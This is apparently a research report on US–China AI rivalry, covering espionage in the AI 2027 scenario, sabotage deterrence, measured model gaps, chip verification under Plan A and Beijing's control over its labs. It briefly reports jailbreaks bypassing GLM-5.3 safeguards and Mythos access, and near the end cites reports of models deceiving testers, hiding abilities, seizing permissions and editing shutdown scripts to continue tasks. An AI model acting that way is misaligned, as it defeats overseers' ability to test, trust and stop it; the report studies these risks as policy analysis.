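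Chip counts would still be useful. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that computing power was the single most important input to winning the AI race, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Experiments and automated researchers both run on chips, so a country with very few chips can't run a large automated lab. But that limit becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because the same chips can do more.

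### Spying and sabotage in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts gathering chips and researchers at a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. American satellites would almost certainly detect the site, but their images would not reveal DeepCent's algorithms.

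China has much better sources, because its spies inside OpenBrain regularly steal algorithmic secrets. Stealing a model's weights is harder. Chinese officials expect to succeed only once, so they debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Russia also tries but fails, because it has not spent years infiltrating the right places.

OpenBrain's own monitoring software detects the theft, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI computing power is at the central site, which has no outside network connections and where teams work separately. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

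The president was willing to sabotage DeepCent and gave the order in February, but the United States was unable to carry it out. The story mentions no American source inside the company at this stage, and recruiting one would have taken years, as it did for China.

The asymmetry is part of the forecast, not evidence about real spy agencies, but it has plausible grounds. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 is typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff, while the Chinese state is moving its researchers to a guarded site.

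### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that rival states could keep one another from building superintelligence first through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state tries.

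The rivals would first spy on the project to find out what to attack. They could then tamper with it covertly, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat can deter only if the rivals can notice the bid in time, tell it apart from ordinary commercial work and stop it, and if the state making the bid believes they can.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. Infrared satellites can spot a missile launch almost at once, but an automated research project has no comparable signature. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. For example, a lab might go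 from having AI do 60% of its research to 95% over a year, and a foreign agency enforcing a ban on automating AI research would have to know roughly where the lab stood.

Deterrence fails if an agency misses a rival's bid, but if the agency reports a bid that isn't there, its government may attack an ordinary data centre. A 5% annual chance of such a mistaken attack would mean about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years.

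*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says states may drift by default into mutual threats of sabotage, but that this arrangement is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's AI development and enough ability to sabotage it. In *AI 2027*, China can see enough of American progress, but the United States lacks the necessary ability to sabotage China's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists precedents for sabotage, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War.

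Germany's wartime nuclear programme shows that an agency can know exactly where a rival's equipment is and still be badly wrong about how far the rival has got. Allied agents knew enough about the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water to wreck it in 1943, but the Allies did not learn until late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if states make their AI projects resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, the cyberattacks fail and the two countries turn to military signals. MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop progress for long. A bombed data centre takes years to replace, but the researchers would still know their algorithms and could try them on other chips.

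*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by appealing to states' incentives. It argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. It adds that the right stabilizing measures could make this impulse safer. The argument gives good reason to expect threats of sabotage, but states would act on their perceptions, which the critics say may be wrong.

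Espionage gives the proposal its best chance of answering the objection that states may be unable to observe a rival's AI progress. A frontier lab has thousands of employees, contractors and devices that spies could target, and in the *AI 2027* scenario Chinese spies learn nearly everything about Agent-2. Inspections agreed to by both states would be more reliable, but a state making a secret bid would not agree to them.

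### How surprising DeepSeek's R1 was

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. On several tests it scored about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries".

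DeepSeek had reported in December that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips of a type Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The figure excluded the cost of earlier experiments and staff, but it was still low. Someone who judged Chinese labs by their chips would have expected them to be further behind.

It is far less clear how much this surprised intelligence agencies. Trump's remark and the fall in Nvidia's shares show how politicians and investors reacted, but the agencies' forecasts remain classified. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023. A former official has reason to say he wasn't surprised, but any analyst could have tried the preview of R1 that DeepSeek put online in November 2024.

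Outsiders learned how capable R1 was because DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on its methods. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own research, its chips would have looked the same to outsiders, who would have had no model to test.

### Measuring the gap

American evaluators often have better access to Chinese models with published weights than to American models, because they can run the open models on their own chips without a company's permission. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

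CAISI's method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A given lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converted the score into months by finding when American models had been at V4's level, which was around the release of GPT-5 eight months earlier.

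Most of the difference between the estimates of two months and eight months came from the choice of tests. On one public mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can choose which public tests to report and may train on the questions, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of the American government and so also has an interest in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance, which makes its estimate more credible.

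In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind when the Oversight Committee votes. DeepSeek's own figures implied the same lag, so officials who accepted them would have thought they faced the committee's dilemma. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months.

Later measurements vary with the skill tested and the organization doing the testing. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

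| Chinese model | Skill | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lags for GLM-5.2 come from comparing its release date with those of the American models that CAISI (2026) judged similar. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine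 months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Evaluators can also work quickly. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026. In the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. CAISI kept publishing such results after officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing evaluations, so the instruction either did not cover Chinese models or did not last.

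A lag of several months is not necessarily reassuring. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that policymakers could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. They relied partly on *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks much as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's figure of five months is close to Epoch's six to seven, so the dispute is mainly about whether defenders can fix their software in that time.

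All these figures compare models that companies have released or announced. If an American lab uses its best model internally for three months before announcing it, a Chinese model that matches it six months after the announcement is nine months behind. If the Chinese lab has also held its model back for three months, the gap is again six months. CAISI cannot test unpublished models, and the House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would deprive American evaluators of their best source.

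### Official assessments and an anonymous tip

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, released its annual public threat assessment in March 2026 and described it as reflecting the insights of the entire intelligence community (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The agencies consider China the "most capable competitor" in AI and emphasize its large talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, they also judge that Beijing wants to overtake the United States by 2030, an aim that had already appeared in the 2025 assessment.

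These judgements concern resources, ambitions and the use of AI, most of which analysts can observe from outside. They would not help an official determine whether a Chinese lab was two or eight months behind, or how much of its research it had automated. The agencies may know more than they publish. The House committees also received classified briefings, and their November report has a classified annex.

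The evidence is weakest for the claim that a China-linked group accessed Mythos. On 13 June, the day after the government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models, Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected such access. The report relied on one unnamed person for this claim. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeated the Semafor report rather than adding a second source, though in its version the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon found.

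The Commerce Department's letter cited a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. This fits a worry about future access at least as well as a discovery of past access. If the tip was accurate, suspicion about a foreign rival helped persuade officials to act against an American lab within days. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, fear of China mostly holds officials back. Officials may have believed the tip even if it was wrong.

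### What Beijing can learn about American labs

The conviction of a former Google engineer is good evidence of Chinese spying. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. The case shows that an insider could take valuable files from a leading AI company, but not that China has stolen a frontier model's weights or has a source who can report on unreleased models, as China does in the scenario.

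Chinese developers have also learned from American models by querying them. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models, which they used to reproduce the models' abilities. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on such copying. They want to restrict Chinese models and may overstate the share, but they cite investigations rather than a single unnamed informant. Developers can learn a great deal about a model by asking it millions of questions, but this doesn't show them what a company's unreleased models can do.

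Closed models seem to worry Beijing because it cannot get access to them. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China privately feared Mythos for this reason. That seems to conflict with the June tip, though a China-linked group might have used Mythos briefly without giving the Chinese government lasting access.

For finished models, the asymmetry is nearly the reverse of the one in *AI 2027*. American testers can download China's best open models and examine them for as long as they like, while Chinese testers have to use the best American models through accounts that companies try to block. Neither side's public evidence covers the research inside the other's labs. American companies have begun to publish some of that research, which makes it available to Chinese analysts as soon as it is available to Congress, as happened with OpenAI's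 loss record in November.

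## What a verified US–China agreement would require each state to see

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's data centres, where they can check what satellites can't show. The two governments don't trust each other, and the agreement has to hold even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Each therefore needs to know where almost all of the other's AI chips are and what they are doing.

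### From the chip factory to the capability ceiling

The controls start with new chips, because so few companies can make them. For example, Nvidia and Huawei design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China can manufacture them. Under Plan A, the two governments order these companies to supply only licensed buyers, who need further permission to resell. Each government sends auditors to check. *Introducing Plan A* treats this as the easy part, since export controls already do some of it. The politics may be harder, because Taiwan would have to admit auditors from China, which claims the island as its territory.

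The governments then count the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, each of which can use a power plant's entire output. Inspectors should be able to find many of the rest through sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo gives a figure of about 99% for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

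Owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other country's auditors may enter. The auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment includes optical taps, which copy the data passing through a site's cables.

Under one proposal, the operator seals a fixed copy of a model and its software, and auditors use such records to rerun a random sample of the answers it gave. The results match exactly if the site was only serving customers, but auditors could not reproduce jobs that were disguised training. If 1% of a site's jobs were disguised training, a random sample of 500 would include at least one more than 99% of the time. This assumes the records are genuine and cover every chip.

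The AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown and has the inspection system in place in 2030. A president who put off paying for the equipment until the danger was obvious would have to prolong the shutdown.

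Once the system works, the two governments set a shared ceiling on how capable AI models may be and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling. They must publish their research, but not their models' weights. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, while researchers use models at that level to work on alignment.

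Each country could also destroy much of the other's newest computing power if the agreement collapsed. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them. New American data centres might go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. If the agreement collapsed without these measures, both countries would restart the race with far more chips than they had when they paused it.

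### How long a hidden project would take

Even a successful count would miss 1.5% of the chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret Chinese project has the computing power of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, out of about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. That is only 0.25% of the world total, so the 1.5% presumably refers to China's own stock, which would then be about 33 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the world total.

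In the scenario, about half of the world's AI computing power goes to research, so the open projects have 200 times as much as the hidden one. The hidden project reaches superintelligence around 2044, 14 years after the restrictions take full effect. One reader asked why this would take so long when the labs in Plan A's racing branch need only about a year from the same point. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power and that the hidden project has very little.

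A simple rule gives the same answer. If the open labs would need one year, and the time a smaller project needs grows with the square root of its disadvantage in computing power, then a project with 1/200 of the computing power would need about 14 years. The rule is much cruder than the project's own model, but it shows roughly how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Share of China's chips hidden | Hidden H100-equivalents | Algorithms as assumed | Algorithms twice as efficient | Algorithms four times as efficient |
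|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 500,000 | 14 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 1.7 million | 8 years | 5 years | 4 years |

If 5% of the chips stayed hidden, the secret project would finish around 2038, while the open labs were still holding back. That estimate assumes the time falls with the square root of computing power, which is only a guess that fits one result. If doubling computing power halved the time instead, hiding 5% would cut it from 14 years to about four. Plan A needs roughly ten years, so it has some slack if the chip count is as accurate as it assumes, but probably none if the count misses 5%.

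Better algorithms would have a similar effect, and the hidden project would get many of them from the research that Plan A requires the open labs to publish. Plan A therefore favors getting most progress from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

A long project is also harder to keep secret. If foreign spies had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 43% chance of staying hidden for eight years and a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14. Hiding more chips would shorten the project and give spies less time to find it, but the larger site would be easier to notice. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million would use up to 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips do the same work with less power. Plan A places its hypothetical Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

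Another reader pointed out that chips may wear out after about five years, and replacements would have to come from factories under inspection. The AI Futures Project thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size. It also gives about a two-thirds chance that governments will have reliable lie detectors by 2040 under Plan A.

### What the governments would have to do

Good equipment would not help unless both governments wanted the agreement. In the scenario, America is willing because its president is assumed to be wise, but China's motives are meant to be believable. Chinese leaders share some of the American fears about AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

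*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a later critique of the plan, doubts that Beijing would see things this way. China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and it might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. Kokotajlo answered that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more. Either way, one party would still be unwilling unless both feared the AI itself more than they feared each other.

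Both states would also need a large staff of inspectors, some to audit factories and data centres and others to judge whether new training methods are safe. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined an American institute with only 200 people when the hard decisions arrive, because an agency can't easily more than double in a year. Doubling every year, it would take four years to reach 3,200. CAISI, the American testing centre, is smaller than that and would have to start growing sooner to reach the same size in time.

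The US government would have to control American companies before it could promise China anything about them. It made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within a day, but no American law lets officials make a lab publish its training methods, which are among its main advantages over competitors. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Chinese labs build heavily on American progress, so he expects American regulation to slow them too. Regulating at home would also let American inspectors practise in American data centres.

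The agreement would then have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each had an 80% chance of producing a government that kept it, the chance of it surviving both would be 64%. In some of Kokotajlo's exercises, a change of administration ended the restrictions.

### Lessons from arms control

*Introducing Plan A* cites the nuclear treaties as evidence that such agreements eventually collapse, and argues that the United States and China should therefore finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

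| Agreement | What it limits | Who checks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Each side, with satellites, exchanged data and visits to bases | About three decades, with a gap; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | Iran's enrichment and stocks of uranium | International inspectors, with instruments at nuclear sites | A little over two years before the United States withdrew in 2018 |
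| Plan A | AI chips and the capability of models | Each side's auditors, with monitoring equipment | About ten years needed |

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which had been negotiated under his predecessor, even though the checks were working and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Better monitoring equipment would not stop a new president from leaving Plan A, though the threat to each side's computing power might make a president hesitate.

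The Iran deal also capped enrichment at 3.67%, which inspectors can measure with instruments. Testers can only estimate how capable an AI model is, and their estimates can be wrong. Inspectors could therefore check Plan A's limits on chips much more reliably than its ceiling on capability.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country has a selfish reason to restrain its own AI, because an AI might turn on its owner, whereas a nuclear weapon is unlikely to. He considers the closest precedent to be the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. For the US and China, he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact. But the wartime allies already had an enemy attacking them, and their cooperation broke down soon after they won. American and Chinese leaders would have to cooperate against a danger that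 some of them might not believe in.

### Disputes, privacy and small computers

Plan A has few rules for settling disagreements. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

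*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that no state would give a rival the power to cripple its economy without first agreeing on how to settle disputes. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the warning of an AI takeover might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Each government would also worry that the other might destroy its chips over an unrelated dispute. Kokotajlo said that he would welcome a better procedure and that bargaining with full information is still safer than the present race. He is probably right, but that doesn't give a cautious leader enough reason to sign.

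According to the same critique, the monitoring would endanger privacy because the taps would let governments read what people and businesses ask AI. Plan A would let providers use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide without keeping records of conversations. The cap on computing power without that privacy protection is a million times higher. Governments could also keep the taps and drop the privacy rules.

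Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that most of the rules apply to factories and large buyers, much as American drug laws apply to the makers and sellers of Xanax. He adds that AI companies already watch their users. OpenAI staff, for example, had debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada. That shows how limited privacy already is, but a tap would let a government bypass the company. Kokotajlo conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use, and even without its ban on new open-weight models, so governments could drop some of the most intrusive rules. Buterin distrusts universal surveillance but supports a treaty on hardware.

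Limits on chips would also fail if someone found a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Alexander cites the project's estimate that training one frontier model today would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for even the Chinese government to enlist secretly. Algorithms ten times as efficient would reduce that to 0.5–1%, and further gains could put training within reach of a much smaller group.

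Some critics would therefore restrict the publication of AI research. Kokotajlo is open to this if it has enough political support, but he worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A commenter also noted that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge. The authors had hoped that companies would invest less in new algorithms if they had to share them. Romeo Dean, who led the verification research according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

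Another proposal is to dismantle the factories and the machines that make advanced chips. Its proponent thinks rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, and he trusts governments to control machines more than he trusts them to control ideas. Kokotajlo said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but cautioned that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a greater advantage if the world had given up most of its computing power.

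Leaders may also explain away whatever the inspectors find. The critic who imagined the 200-person institute described how regulators could fall behind even if nobody hid any chips. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new technique. Academics notice that its model seems smarter, but by the time American regulators ask for details, other companies have copied the method. A month later, tests show signs of scheming, and another month passes before the institute calls a president who is busy with a war. The critic thinks this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by half at most.

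Plan A's appendix on failure describes similar cases, in which regulators defer to companies or approve a system because they want it to succeed. Plan A's main safeguard is publicity, which lets outside researchers and rival governments see the same evidence as the regulators and object. This would have helped in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's committee hears mostly from OpenBrain. It would help less if every government were earning a lot from the technique in question.

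### What governments could build now

Governments already do part of the chip tracking. According to Alexander, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to verify certain customers' identities and physical security and to have chips tested by an independent laboratory. Plan A would extend such checks to many more chips and let a rival inspect the results, which is a large political step but needs no scientific breakthrough.

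The monitoring inside data centres is much less advanced. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also disputes that the agreement would work without trust, because each side would have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring hardware and the people who interpret the rules, and believe that the other's inspectors were not simply spying.

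In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more optimistic that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. If a military kept foreign auditors away from its computers, counting commercial chips could not close the resulting gap in verification.

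Plan A makes a reasonable case that two determined governments could track most large stocks of chips. Engineers have yet to prove its design for monitoring research, and it assumes political will without explaining where that would come from. IFP, the think tank that wants a larger CAISI, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by each opening one data centre to the other's auditors, to test whether the equipment works and whether either government would tolerate inspections.

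## How much control the Chinese party-state has over its AI developers

Plan A can work only if Beijing makes companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba comply with the agreements it signs. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders have even more control and merge the country's competing labs within about a year. China's party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs, has more ways to pressure a company than Washington does. By December 2026 it had used them mostly to police content, keep technology and people in the country, and control ownership. Officials may know much less about what the most advanced models can do.

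### Centralization in the scenario and in 2026

In the story, the General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, which he distrusts. In mid-2026, party hawks persuade him that China can no longer ignore the AI race, and he starts to nationalize AI research. AI companies have to share information immediately. Over the following year, their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool algorithms, data and computing power.

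The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a vast data centre and secure homes and offices for researchers. More than 80% of new chips go there, and by February 2027 the zone has 40% of China's AI computing power. If the zone started empty in mid-2026 and received 80% of new chips but no old ones, China's total stock would have to double in about eight months for the zone to reach that share. Otherwise officials would have to take chips from companies already using them.

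No such merger or zone had become public by December 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun were still separate companies with their own models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several broad measures, according to the risk consultancy AKE's briefing *China* (2026). MiniMax unveiled M4 in December. The labs also raised private money, including a reported $15 billion for DeepSeek from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

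Xi Jinping seems to view AI differently from the scenario's fictional leader. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), Xi considers AI transformative but does not want it to distract policymakers from more important goals. The scenario may therefore be less accurate about his willingness to centralize AI than about his power to do so.

### What officials can see and stop

| Instrument | What officials can learn | What they can stop |
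|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | The company's security assessment and how the model answers test questions | A launch to the Chinese public |
| Content and labelling rules | What an app shows its users | An app, or particular kinds of output |
| Party cells and state shareholdings | Company plans that reach the cell or the board | Little by vote alone |
| Guidance on chip purchases | Which chips companies want | Orders for foreign chips |
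| Travel and deal approvals | Who wants to leave or sell | Departures and foreign takeovers |
| Export registration | A model's size, training computation and data | Transfer of the technology abroad |
| State funding | The recipient's plans and accounts | Further money or cheap computing power |
| Informal pressure | Whatever the company discloses when asked | Potentially anything, if senior leaders care enough |

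The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, runs the registration system. A company must assess its model's security and file the results before it offers a chatbot to the public. Baidu announced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese Agent-2 that worked only on its developer's research would need no registration, so Beijing's main check on AI developers has the same gap as the European code.

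Registration also tests mainly for unacceptable content. Under the standard that accompanied it in 2024, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Once a service is running, the CAC can punish it for what it shows users. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking labelling rules. The burden of compliance is large enough that Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, warned investors about it when applying to list its shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu had to follow at least half a dozen AI regulations, according to the New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

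Party rules call for a party cell in any company with at least three party members. In 2018, after regulators closed a ByteDance joke app for vulgarity, the founder apologized publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company. The state can also buy a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021, state investors, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, who is better placed to pass on information and warnings than to run the company. The appointee would also learn little about a dangerous experiment that researchers never reported to the board.

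Chip guidance shows that the party-state can more easily tell developers to stop buying a foreign chip than make a domestic replacement work. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. The newspaper had earlier reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after repeated failures. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Chinese labs still want more high-end chips and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones.

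Officials have been just as firm about ownership and foreign travel. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on travel abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that spouses and children of some executives now need Beijing's permission for even a short trip. The travel limits help keep knowledge in the country but do not require anyone to share it with the government.

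Officials may eventually learn more about the models through export registration. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. A company would have to register before exporting anything on the list. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the thresholds for large models include more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and MiniMax's M4 has 2.7 trillion, so both would exceed the size threshold.

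DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days of the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, although the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. Large companies evidently do not wait for a Chinese rule to become final before complying. The draft's computing threshold matches the one in California's SB 53, but the draft is mainly about where technology and data go. Companies can still offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app or an online interface.

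State funding for AI comes from many sources. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The central government also supports national computing networks and data centres in western China, which *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) treats as the foundation of the government's AI strategy. Lawfare argues that companies follow Beijing's priorities because they depend on it for resources, and that tighter American export controls deepen this dependence. Companies that can't buy foreign chips have more reason to please the officials or firms that allocate domestic ones.

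The party-state's reach may be widest when it pressures companies informally. In 2020 the securities regulator stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) adds that officials talked about prosecuting leaks under national security law and limiting who could fund start-ups. Officials could discuss unreleased models with the companies without a new law, but they still depended on the companies to describe those models.

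Even registered services can do things the regulator doesn't know about. According to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA, the CAC was checking in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, an American model that had never been registered in China was answering Chinese users.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials have described the most serious dangers of AI in writing. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted under the CAC's guidance by TC260, a national standards committee, lists models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or take system permissions without authorization. It cites reports of models that changed shutdown scripts to continue a task. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control its direction.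 These dangers include much of what happens with Agent-4.

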